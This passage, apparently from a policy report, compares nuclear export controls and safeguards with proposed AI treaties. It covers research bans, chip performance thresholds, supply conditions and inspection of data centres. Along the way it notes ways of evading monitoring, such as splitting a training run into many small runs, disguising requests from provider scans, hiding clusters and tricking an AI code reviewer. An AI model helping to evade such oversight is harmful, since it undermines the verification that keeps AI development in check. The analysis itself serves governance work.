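| A provider's hosted model designs training experiments for the laboratory, and no employee reads the requests | No | No | Yes |

The purpose test would probably cover few of the people whose help matters, because most of them want pay, customers or academic credit. It would cover a government agent or somebody who believed in the laboratory's cause. An AI treaty that adopted Sweden's word "intentionally" would therefore achieve little.

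The effect test covers everyone except the professor, but it would make a scientist responsible for what strangers did with a paper. It would also discourage harmless contacts, since nobody can predict which ideas will matter. The test also has limits. If the hosted model only wrote the laboratory's payroll software, and so freed its engineers for the secret project, the help would resemble the ten jeeps.

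Knowledge is the best general standard, because it gives people a rule they can follow. The technician should refuse the work, and the engineer should leave on discovering the project. But the standard rewards ignorance, since a provider that kept no records of what clients did with its model would face less legal risk than one that checked. Drafters could borrow the American definition, which counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and require providers to identify clients who buy large amounts of computation for AI development. The treaty should also specify whether a provider has knowledge when its automated filter flags a request that no employee reads.

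The knowledge test does not fit publication, because an author rarely knows who will read a paper. A treaty that aimed to stop publication would need a separate rule, as it would for the publication of weights. Paragraph 4 provides one by naming "publishing", but the rule should be limited to methods on a list that scientists can consult before they publish.

All these tests apply to whoever gives the assistance, but the treaty binds states. A government should be in breach if it knowingly assists, or if it fails to forbid and punish such assistance by people in its jurisdiction. It should not be in breach merely because an engineer lied about a new job.

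### What inspectors could verify

Scher catalogues 28 ways to check whether a country is complying with limits on AI research, without taking a position on which research to prohibit. Governments could start using some of them at once, such as interviewing researchers, gathering intelligence, protecting whistleblowers, and requiring several employees in different parts of a company to sign statements that no banned work is under way. Governments could also pay informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

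Scher favours automated methods for known AI companies. An AI system could read all of a company's research code and report only suspected violations, so that foreign inspectors would not see trade secrets. Inspectors would still need proof that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody had tricked the AI system. Resident auditors would be simpler. The US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at power plants since 1978. Methods that check what chips are doing mostly need more research.

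The hardest problem is a secret data centre, which could test new ideas and run AI systems that propose them. Once such systems can do the research by themselves, a secret project will need chips but few human experts, so fewer people might reveal it. As a partial remedy, Scher suggests that inspectors could review training runs on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. A covert group could still discover a technique but could not easily use it on the largest machines.

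Most of these methods would reveal research, not the assistance that led to it. Of the five acts in the table, publication and university courses are already public. Machine makers keep service records that inspectors could compare with the locations of known factories. For job changes, Article IX of the MIRI draft suggests monitoring the employment of people who used to work on restricted topics. Article IX of the earlier version, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would also have monitored their whereabouts. Funding other work for them might be more effective than surveillance. From 1994 an international centre funded peaceful work for former Soviet weapons scientists so that they had less reason to sell their skills.

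Hosted research is difficult to verify. Many providers already scan requests for forbidden uses, and Scher thinks adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. Proving to foreign inspectors that the scan covered everything would be much harder, because a client could disguise the work or run a model on chips that nobody monitors.

Scher also informally guesses that credibly enforced criminal penalties would reduce effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. This is plausible for companies and investors, who have a lot to lose, but less so for a government that secretly orders the work. Scher warns that governments could misuse several of the methods for political repression. An authoritarian government could use a register of where scientists work and what they study for purposes unrelated to AI.

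### Free speech, open science and the drafters' reply

The strongest legal precedent for banning publication is the American secrecy rule for nuclear weapon designs, known as the "born secret" doctrine. It dates from the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and applies even to a private citizen who has never seen a classified document.

*United States v. The Progressive* tested the born-secret doctrine in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and tours of weapons factories, and planned to explain it in *The Progressive*, a political magazine. Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe free speech, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation. The government later dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether the doctrine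 was constitutional.

The case only weakly supports a ban on AI research papers. It shows that a judge may restrain publication when the possible harm is extreme, and MIRI's argument about extinction has the same form as Judge Warren's. But that reasoning could justify almost any censorship if a court considered only the size of the harm and not its likelihood. The order also failed in practice, because other people could reach the same conclusions and print them. AI methods are at least as easy to rediscover, and far more people work on them than ever worked on hydrogen bombs.

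American controls on encryption had a similar weakness. Until 1996 the government treated strong encryption as a military item and restricted its export. Supporters of the encryption program PGP published its source code as a printed book, sent the book abroad legally, and scanned the pages back into a computer. A training method can be much shorter than PGP's source code, so it could be even easier to export in print.

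Scientists also object on grounds that do not depend on American law. Open publication lets others find mistakes, and some of the methods that make AI more capable also help researchers to study and control it. The drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but point out that scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, for example, biologists agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. However, a coalition led by two governments would impose the limits on AI research, rather than leaving scientists to set their own.

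The drafters' main reply is that limits on computation would fail without limits on research. They assume that the computation needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, so a model that now requires 10²⁴ FLOP would require only 10²² after a little over four years. The largest unmonitored cluster could then train it in about a week. A single breakthrough could make this possible sooner. The drafters cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of ordinary progress.

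This is a good argument that a fixed limit on computation will not last. The alternative is to keep lowering the limit, which would eventually require inspectors to monitor home computers. The drafters doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. People who reject restrictions on research but support a long halt therefore need another way to stop small machines from becoming dangerous.

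The argument does not show that a ban on teaching and publishing would slow progress enough. If progress fell in proportion to effort, and effort fell to 10%, Scher's upper estimate, the same hundredfold reduction would take about 42 years. Progress would probably fall by less than effort, because researchers would pursue the most promising ideas first and AI systems could replace some of the missing people. The benefit could still be large, but it would depend mainly on companies ending expensive research programmes rather than on changes to university teaching.

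A narrower ban would cover only methods tested in large experiments. Scher notes that many ideas work in small tests but fail at full scale, and some of the most important innovations bring much of their benefit only in large training runs. Inspectors are also more likely to notice large experiments. This ban would leave most university teaching and publishing alone and let small-scale research continue. If that research accounted for half of the yearly improvement, the hundredfold reduction would take about eight years instead of four.

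## From the Zangger Committee's trigger list to lists of AI chips and equipment

Large experiments need many chips, so a treaty that controls them has to specify which hardware it covers. The NPT's supply rule describes the equipment it covers only as "especially designed or prepared" for work with fissile material, and nuclear suppliers have spent more than fifty years turning that phrase into lists of goods. The US government has written similar entries for AI chips since 2022 and has had to change them much faster.

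### How suppliers defined "especially designed or prepared"

In 1971, fifteen governments that sold nuclear goods, or expected to, began meeting in Vienna under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger. They wanted a shared definition of the treaty's phrase and export conditions that would keep competition fair, according to a paper that the Zangger Committee (2026) submitted to the latest NPT review conference. Without a common list, a government that read the phrase narrowly could take orders away from stricter rivals.

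The committee agreed on two memoranda in 1972, and the IAEA circulated them in September 1974. Memorandum A covers nuclear materials such as natural uranium and plutonium, and Memorandum B covers plants and equipment, including reactors and the machinery for enriching uranium. The two memoranda became known as the trigger list because exporting a listed item triggers the requirement for IAEA safeguards.

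The Zangger Committee is informal, and its decisions are not legally binding. Each member declares that it will apply the list through its own export laws. Changing the list therefore requires the consent of all the members (now 39, including China, Russia and the United States) but not an amendment to the NPT.

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. The main suppliers, including France, then outside the NPT, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its first guidelines, published in 1978, also covered heavy water production plants, and the Zangger Committee added these plants to its own list that December.

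Iraq exposed a different weakness by buying much of the equipment for a secret enrichment programme as ordinary industrial goods. It was a party to the NPT and accepted inspections, but inspectors found the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. One of its methods separated uranium with large electromagnets, an American technique from the Second World War that other countries had abandoned. In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on a second list, for dual-use goods such as precision machine tools. Exporting these goods requires a government licence but does not automatically lead to inspections. The Zangger Committee added equipment for electromagnetic separation to the trigger list in 1994.

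### What an entry looks like

An entry usually combines a description with measurements. The current entry for centrifuge rotor tubes, the spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, covers "especially designed or prepared" cylinders with walls up to 12 millimetres thick and a diameter between 75 and 650 millimetres. The cylinders must also be made of one of several strong, light materials, such as maraging steel with a tensile strength of at least 1.95 gigapascals. The unshaped steel is on the dual-use list because makers of aircraft parts and tools also buy it.

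Measurements alone cannot identify a centrifuge part. In 2001 Iraq tried to import thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 millimetres across with walls 3.3 millimetres thick. Those dimensions fit the trigger list entry, and most American intelligence agencies concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators established that Iraq had wanted them for artillery rockets. Whether the tubes were "especially designed" for enrichment depended on Iraq's plans, which nobody could measure.

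The Zangger Committee has revised its list thirteen times since 1974, about once every four years, not counting a correction of minor errors. Most revisions added detail, sometimes too late. For example, the committee expanded the section on centrifuges in February 1984, several years after Pakistan had begun enriching uranium with imported parts. Other revisions removed goods that now had other uses. Since November 2025 the list has covered heavy water and deuterium only if they are for use in a reactor, which helps electronics companies that use deuterium to make chips and screens.

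### How the United States measures an AI chip

The main American entry for AI chips, 3A090, relies on a figure called total processing performance (TPP). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* uses the same figure and gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the numbers multiplied

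A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. An Nvidia H100 performs 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. It works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives almost the same TPP. The calculation ignores "sparse" speeds, the higher figures that makers advertise for chips that can skip zeros.

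A second figure, performance density, is TPP divided by the area of the chip's processing silicon in square millimetres. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.4.

The first version of the entry, from October 2022, was simpler and covered chips that scored at least 4,800 on an earlier form of TPP and could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and links that ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. A month later Nvidia introduced the A800 for Chinese customers, with the same processing performance but links that ran at 400 gigabytes per second. The H800, a similar version of the H100, followed in 2023.

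These changes did little to prevent the training of advanced models. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s and spent much of its engineering effort working around the slower links.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the condition on link speed. It also replaced the old performance formula, because exporters had found several ways to calculate it. From November 2023 the strictest part of the entry, 3A090.a, covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. A less strict part, 3A090.b, covered chips in two lower ranges:

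- TPP from 2,400 to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 to 5.92
- TPP of 1,600 or more, with a density from 3.2 to 5.92

The density test makes it harder to replace one large chip with several small ones. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card, has a TPP of about 1,940, but eight of them together nearly match an H100. The 2023 rule covers the L4 because its density is about 6.6.

Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt if their TPP is below 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,285, so it was on the list. Nvidia soon offered Chinese gamers the RTX 4090D, which has a TPP of about 4,710.

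The table applies the 2022 and 2023 limits to these chips, using Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Links, GB per second | 2022 limits | 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Listed | Listed |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Not listed | Listed |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Listed | Listed |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | Not listed | Listed |
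| L4 | 1,940 | 6.6 | 64 | Not listed | Listed |
| RTX 4090D | 4,710 | 7.7 | 64 | Not listed | Exempt |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not listed | Not listed |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the 2023 limits. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 148 × 16, or 2,368, under the limit of 2,400. Dividing that by the chip's area of 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, under the limit of 3.2 that applies to chips with a lower TPP.

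The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing performance, but it reads its memory faster, at 4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350. Memory speed matters most when a chip runs a trained model, because the chip must read the model's weights repeatedly to generate an answer. The American formula measured how much a chip could contribute to training and left out much of its usefulness for running trained models.

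### Memory, equipment and the limits in late 2026

The government has since added tests for memory. In December 2024 it listed high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside the processor in most AI chips. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the H20 and any chip that matched its memory or link speed also needed a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) combined processing and memory in a single test. Officials now consider individual applications to sell China chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, instead of normally refusing them. AMD's MI325X falls just under both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 also qualifies, but its newer B200, with a TPP of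 about 36,000, does not. All three chips remain on the control list.

The November 2026 rule on remote use applies when a data centre, or several linked ones, provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes, according to Morrison Foerster. That equals about 758 H100s. The law firm lists no change to the limits for individual chips, so the 2022 figure of 4,800 still helps to decide which chips need a licence.

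Equipment for making chips has its own entries. A control list reproduced in Westcon-Comstor's *Annex a ECCN categories* covers lithography machines that use light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres or can print features of 45 nanometres or less. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines qualify because they use light of 13.5 nanometres. Its older immersion machines use light of exactly 193 nanometres, so they qualify only if they can print small enough features. The formula for the smallest feature size multiplies the wavelength by 0.35 and divides it by the numerical aperture, a measure of how much light the lens gathers. For an aperture of 1.35, the result is 50 nanometres, just above the limit.

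Chip makers can nevertheless print much finer patterns with immersion machines by exposing each layer several times. In 2023 the Dutch and American governments added tests based on how precisely a machine aligns one layer with the next. As with the A800, the original limit used a relevant measure but left open another way to reach the same result.

Measuring a chip's performance is easier than judging a buyer's plans, but someone still has to measure it. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample from each shipment for the sales it may now approve. A factory that makes chips to another company's design may not know how they perform. The 2023 rule therefore directed factories to investigate orders for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A treaty could use the same two features to determine which production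 lines inspectors should visit.

### What the MIRI draft puts on its list

The MIRI draft defines AI chips as specialised circuits "designed primarily for AI computations", and adds that hardware designed for other purposes may count if people can effectively repurpose it. This definition is close to the NPT's wording, but broader. A bracketed note leaves the precise definition to an annex, and other notes do the same for manufacturing equipment, production facilities and the stages of production that inspectors would monitor.

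| Object | US rules in late 2026 | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Limits on TPP and density, with an exemption for some chips not meant for data centres | Chips designed primarily for AI, or suitable for it; details left to an annex |
| Other advanced chips | No general performance limit | Chips made at 28 nanometres or better |
| Memory | Separate entry for high-bandwidth memory | Counts towards the size of a cluster; inspectors also monitor its production |
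| Manufacturing equipment | Detailed technical entries | Equipment to make, test, assemble or package AI chips; full list left to an annex |
| Large clusters | 12,000,000 TPP provided to companies from embargoed countries | More than 16 H100-equivalents (253,184 TPP), or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory |

The definition of advanced chips covers far more than AI chips. Factories began mass-producing 28-nanometre chips in about 2011, and nearly all current phones and laptops, and many cars, contain a processor that meets the definition. The draft would not restrict trade in these chips between parties, but would require authorisation to sell them to non-parties. The 28-nanometre figure also needs a technical definition, because such names are largely marketing labels and do not correspond to the size of any one part of a transistor.

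MIRI concedes that no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. It avoids much of the problem by counting the total capacity of a cluster. Chips count together if they are in the same place, the connections between their servers exceed 25 gigabits per second, or they work on the same task. A single rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips is over the limit, and so is Huawei's CloudMatrix 384. The formula works for any maker's chips, so it doesn't need updating when a company renames a product.

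The memory test is an improvement on the earlier draft from If Anyone Builds It, which counted only processing power. Under that draft, a company could have kept 107 H20s outside inspection, with about 10 terabytes of memory in total, enough to hold three copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro at one byte per parameter. The November 2025 version limits the company to 13 H20s outside inspection.

The cluster limit would affect more people than MIRI suggests. MIRI argues in its draft that nobody would exceed the limit by accident, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000. But 48 RTX 4090 graphics cards also exceed it, and they cost about $77,000 at their launch price of $1,599 each. An animation studio or a large gaming café could have that many in one building. Read literally, the draft would subject these businesses to inspection, because it counts chips in the same place even if they aren't connected.

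### Where the figure of sixteen comes from

MIRI chose the limit so that an uninspected cluster would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. One H100 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and MIRI assumes it runs at half that speed, or 0.99 × 10¹⁵. At that rate, sixteen H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about 632,000 seconds and take a hundred times as long to reach 10²⁴.

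A week is short enough that a small company could train a permitted model without involving inspectors. A lower limit would give more protection but be harder to enforce. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. It is unsure about those with 1,000 and expects those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

The two-year figure depends on 8-bit training. TPP multiplies speed by bit length, so a chip that works twice as fast on numbers half as long has the same score. Newer chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, and a cluster of them at the 16-chip limit could perform 10²⁴ operations in one year. The draft counts every operation, so the run would still be forbidden, but inspectors would have half as long to discover it. Drafters could fix this by also limiting operations per second at any precision.

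### Especially designed or dual-use

Having peaceful uses does not make an AI chip dual-use in the nuclear sense. A power reactor is peaceful too, and it is on the trigger list because its designers built it to use nuclear material. The corresponding test for a chip is whether its maker designed it for AI. Nvidia's H100 easily meets that test, with its high-bandwidth memory and circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers. Weather forecasters and other scientists also use H100s, but Nvidia sells them mainly for AI.

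Gaming cards are dual-use goods, since they can train models but most buyers want them for graphics. Lithography machines are too, because the same machine can print processors for phones and for AI data centres. An AI treaty could therefore follow the nuclear suppliers and keep two lists, a stricter one for data-centre AI chips and another for gaming cards and chip-making machines. The cluster limit would still apply to a large enough cluster of gaming cards.

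A test based on purpose would have prevented some of the redesigns, since the A800 was plainly a chip for AI regardless of the speed of its links. Numerical limits give exporters certainty, but chip makers can also use them to work out exactly how much performance to remove. Relying on purpose alone is risky too, as the aluminium tubes show, because governments may disagree about what an item is for and its maker has a reason to describe it as harmless. The best entry would cover any chip designed for AI data centres and use numerical limits to catch other chips that are just as capable.

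A treaty could also use a chip's purpose as grounds for exempting it. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked companies for ways to build chips that could not train large models. One suggestion was to sell sets of up to 256 chips that could send or receive no more than one gigabyte per second outside the set. If the limit resisted tampering, a treaty could exempt those chips. The limit would also address Ansari's complaint that current controls cannot stop a buyer from combining weaker chips.

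### When the numbers go out of date

The physics behind the nuclear lists does not change. A centrifuge that could enrich uranium in 1974 can still do so, so the Zangger Committee could go a few years between revisions of its list. Limits on computers become outdated much sooner. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4 desktop as a supercomputer because it was fast enough to fall under American export controls. The limits rose repeatedly, and in 2006 the United States replaced the formula for calculating computer performance after the Wassenaar countries agreed on a new one, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) records.

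Lists of AI chips face the same pressure. The TPP of Nvidia's leading chip rose from about 5,000 in 2020 to 36,000 in 2024, and ordinary graphics cards have already passed the 4,800 threshold. If the threshold stays fixed, the list will cover more consumer goods over time, and governments will want to raise it.

Better algorithms are a reason to lower the cluster limit. At the threefold yearly improvement MIRI assumes, a model that would take sixteen H100s two years to train today would take them 81 days two years from now. To preserve the original delay, the parties would then have to lower the limit to fewer than two H100s, and after three years a single H100 would exceed it. The draft's restrictions on research are meant to slow these improvements.

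The procedure for changing the list therefore matters more for AI than it did for nuclear goods. The United States can act quickly because it needs nobody's agreement, yet it took about a year to close the gap that allowed sales of the A800. The Bureau of Industry and Security defended the sudden start of its 2022 controls by arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. A committee of 39 governments that decides by consensus would give buyers far more than six months' notice.

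The MIRI draft allows faster changes, because the director-general's power to make urgent thirty-day changes covers limits on cluster size as well as on training. But a lasting change needs the approval of both the United States and China, so either country could keep an outdated limit in place by refusing to agree. Drafters could prevent this by putting a schedule of falling limits in the annex, so that each reduction would take effect unless the parties jointly decided to stop it.

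## Supplying AI chips only to inspected facilities

Article III, paragraph 2 of the NPT allows suppliers to sell listed nuclear goods only if the nuclear material involved is under safeguards. Two proposals adapt this rule to AI chips, and both place stricter requirements on the buyer.

### Two versions of the supply rule

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would work alongside an International AI Agency. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that the agency had found compliant with its safeguards. These safeguards are mainly standards for regulating AI developers. A compliant government would make companies announce frontier training runs in advance, protect their models against theft, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. A state found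 non-compliant could regain access to the chips by correcting the fault.

At first, the only suppliers the agreement would need are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would begin by giving each advanced chip an identity number and recording its owners in a registry, which could start with reports from six companies. Audits of suppliers would follow, then security features on the chips. Members would withhold chips from states outside the agency only in the last stage. Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies, without China.

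Article VI of the MIRI draft forbids any sale of AI chips that the coalition's technical body has not authorised. The body would normally approve sales among parties and refuse sales to outsiders. Sales of chip-making equipment, even between parties, need the consent of the whole Executive Council. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* attributes the difference to how long the goods last. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a country could join the agreement, build factories with imported machines, and then leave.

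The MIRI draft would also control chips after they are sold. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site. Each party would have to register its large clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. If inspectors could not establish what a cluster was doing, the operator would have to switch it off, a requirement the IAEA has no power to impose on a reactor.

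| | NPT Article III.2 | Secure Chips Agreement | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer opens to inspection | Nuclear material involved in the sale | Its regulation of frontier AI, including large data centres | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Can a country outside the system buy? | Yes, if the material is inspected | Only by joining the agency and complying | Normally no |
| Do the leading powers accept inspection? | The treaty does not require it | Yes, if they join the agency | Yes |

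MIRI's commentary cites Article III, paragraph 2 as a precedent for "transfer embargoes", describing it as a promise by nuclear-weapon states not to provide nuclear material or specialised equipment. This description omits the safeguards condition, which begins with "unless", and so presents a rule for permitting trade as a ban. The paragraph also binds every party, not just nuclear-weapon states. The notes to Article VII do correctly describe the nuclear bargain as access to materials in return for inspection.

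The draft offers chips in exchange for inspections only to members. Under the NPT, a country that refuses to join can still buy a reactor if it lets inspectors track the fuel. Under Article VI of the draft, a non-member that invited inspectors into a new data centre would still face a presumption of denial, and the draft gives no criteria for an exception. This puts more pressure on countries to join, but it gives up a chance to inspect the ones that don't.

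### How nuclear suppliers widened the condition

Nuclear suppliers argued for decades about how much a buyer should have to open to inspection. Article III, paragraph 1 of the NPT already put all of its members' peaceful nuclear activities under safeguards. A country outside the treaty had to accept safeguards only on what it bought, so it could open an imported reactor to inspectors while running an uninspected enrichment plant elsewhere. Countries that stayed out, such as India, Pakistan, Argentina and Brazil, could therefore buy on easier terms than countries that joined.

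The reactor that made the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test came with even weaker terms. Canada had agreed in the 1950s to supply it on a promise of peaceful use, without international inspection, and India called its test a peaceful nuclear explosion. That promise had proved too weak, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1978 guidelines required inspection of listed exports and a promise not to use them in any nuclear explosion. The suppliers could not yet agree to require inspection of the buyer's other nuclear facilities.

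A strict supplier gains little if the buyer can go to a competitor. Some nuclear suppliers demanded full-scope safeguards, meaning inspection of all the buyer's nuclear activities, and lost business. Canada wanted Argentina to accept such safeguards. In 1979 Argentina chose a West German reactor and a Swiss heavy water plant, although the Canadian offer was cheaper.

The discovery of Iraq's secret programme helped end that competition. In April 1992 the group made full-scope safeguards a condition of new supply to non-nuclear-weapon states. The rule exempted existing contracts and exports needed for safety. Russia used the first exemption to build reactors in India under a 1988 agreement. It used the second to send India fuel in 2001, over the objections of most other members. China joined the group in 2004 and later built two more reactors in Pakistan, citing an earlier agreement. Both exemptions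 had reasonable purposes, but the supplier decided for itself whether a sale qualified.

In September 2008, sixteen years after adopting the full-scope rule, the group exempted India from it altogether. The United States, the rule's main sponsor, had promised India civil nuclear trade in 2005 and wanted it as a partner in Asia, and American, French and Russian companies hoped to sell it reactors. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted but gave way under American pressure. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests, but kept its other reactors and its weapons plants closed to inspectors.

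Critics of the exemption pointed out that India had little uranium of its own. Importing fuel for its civil reactors would let it keep more domestic uranium for weapons, even if inspectors accounted for all the imported fuel.

Chips allow the same substitution. Suppose a country has 100,000 uninspected chips, of which 60,000 run existing models and 40,000 train new ones. It buys 60,000 more chips for an inspected data centre and moves its existing models there. Inspectors will find nothing wrong at the new site, but the country now has 100,000 chips for secret training instead of 40,000. An AI treaty therefore needs the full-scope condition from the start. The MIRI draft includes this condition, because it requires each party to declare all its large clusters. Belfield's agency would need the same information before it could find a country compliant.

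The 1992 exemptions for old contracts matter too, because companies order data centres years in advance. A treaty should set an early cut-off date for exempting old contracts and let the inspectorate, rather than the seller, decide which ones qualify.

### What inspectors could check at a data centre

Nuclear-style accounting suits chips better than model weights, because inspectors can notice a missing chip, but weights can be copied without removing the original. Ansari rates twenty ways of monitoring and controlling AI hardware by how ready they are for use. Physical inspection is possible now, but most methods for proving what chips have computed still need research.

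| What inspectors want to know | Can they find out now? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Yes on a visit; remote checks are close to ready | Undeclared sites |
| How many there are | Yes, by comparing serial numbers with a registry | No global registry exists |
| How much power they use | Yes | Other computing can look the same |
| Whether they are training a model | Often, if the operator cooperates | Nobody has shown that it works against deliberate disguise |
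| How many calculations they have done | No | Needs secure meters on the chips |

Remote location checks rely on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and measures how long the answer takes. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within ten milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. If a server in Dubai received a reply within one millisecond, the chip would have to be within 150 kilometres, so it could be in Abu Dhabi but not in Tehran. A reply that took ten milliseconds could come from either city. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but cannot make it seem closer than it is. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

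Power use is a cruder signal. Training the language model BLOOM drew an average of about 150 kilowatts, but a climate simulation can draw power just as steadily. No published study gives the rate of false alarms. Power readings also do little to help find clusters near the MIRI limit, because sixteen H100s draw only about 11 kilowatts, as much as a home charger for an electric car.

Software can often recognise training from how chips use memory, power and the network. In one set of tests it was 95% accurate across ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, it would raise many false alarms if training were rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs were training runs and the software classified 95% of each kind of job correctly, it would flag 95 training runs and 495 other jobs. The tests also assumed a cooperative operator. Ansari cites an analysis showing that somebody could in theory disguise BLOOM's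 training, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP, as 58 runs of 10²² FLOP. The MIRI draft requires no report for runs up to that size.

MIRI suggests connecting chips with slow cables, since training needs much faster links than running a finished model. This was reasonable for the training methods of 2025 but may not keep working. Ansari reports that in some research, large-scale training needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth, and that the scattered machines used to train one model, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only every 38 minutes.

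A secure meter on each chip would be a better check, because it could add up calculations however the operator divided them. The H100 already has counters, but its owner can access them through the chip's control software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take eighteen months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work began in early 2027, enough chips would have meters sometime between mid-2032 and early 2035.

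Until then, a treaty would depend on people and cameras at the site. The method is familiar: according to MIRI's commentary, the IAEA already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals. On-site monitoring can show that a declared cluster is not training a large model, but MIRI concedes that it is much harder to check whether an existing model is being used for forbidden AI research.

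### What the United States has asked of buyers

American export policy has come close to safeguarded supply once, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to supply advanced chips to companies and destinations that would accept security conditions. Most countries outside the allied group could each import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 790 million by the end of 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double that limit. A company that met American security and reporting standards could install up to 320,000 H100-equivalents in a country by the end of 2027.

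This was a condition in the style of Article III, but one supplier wrote it, judged compliance and could change it alone. The Commerce Department stopped enforcing it before the quotas had limited any sale, and since then the US government has mostly set terms deal by deal. In November 2025 it authorised G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements. Its announcement gave few details of those requirements, so a competitor or a neighbouring state has little way to tell whether the two companies are meeting them. It would be easier to tell if an international agency published its findings.

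In January 2026, US policy on selling chips such as the H200 to China changed from refusal to conditional approval. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, exporters must certify that American buyers have enough chips, have the chips tested, verify customers' identities and guard against remote use by others. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also lists a 25% tariff and a cap on volume, set at half of what the seller supplies to American customers. None of these conditions requires Chinese data centres to admit foreign inspectors, although inspection is the main thing that nuclear suppliers want in return for their goods.

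A condition on supply gives the supplier leverage only if the buyer still wants the chips. The US government approved licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional records cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If all of them were H200s, they would equal about 5% of the world capacity that Stanford HAI counted. But the records are marked "Approved, not shipped", and Chinese officials had discouraged companies from buying American chips. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China despite the approvals, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

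Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips performed like H100s and worked together at half speed, they could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two hours. With 10,000 chips, it would take 28 hours. Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments considered diversion small and insignificant. Diversion matters under a treaty with a limit as low as MIRI's, though it may have been insignificant in the race to build the largest models.

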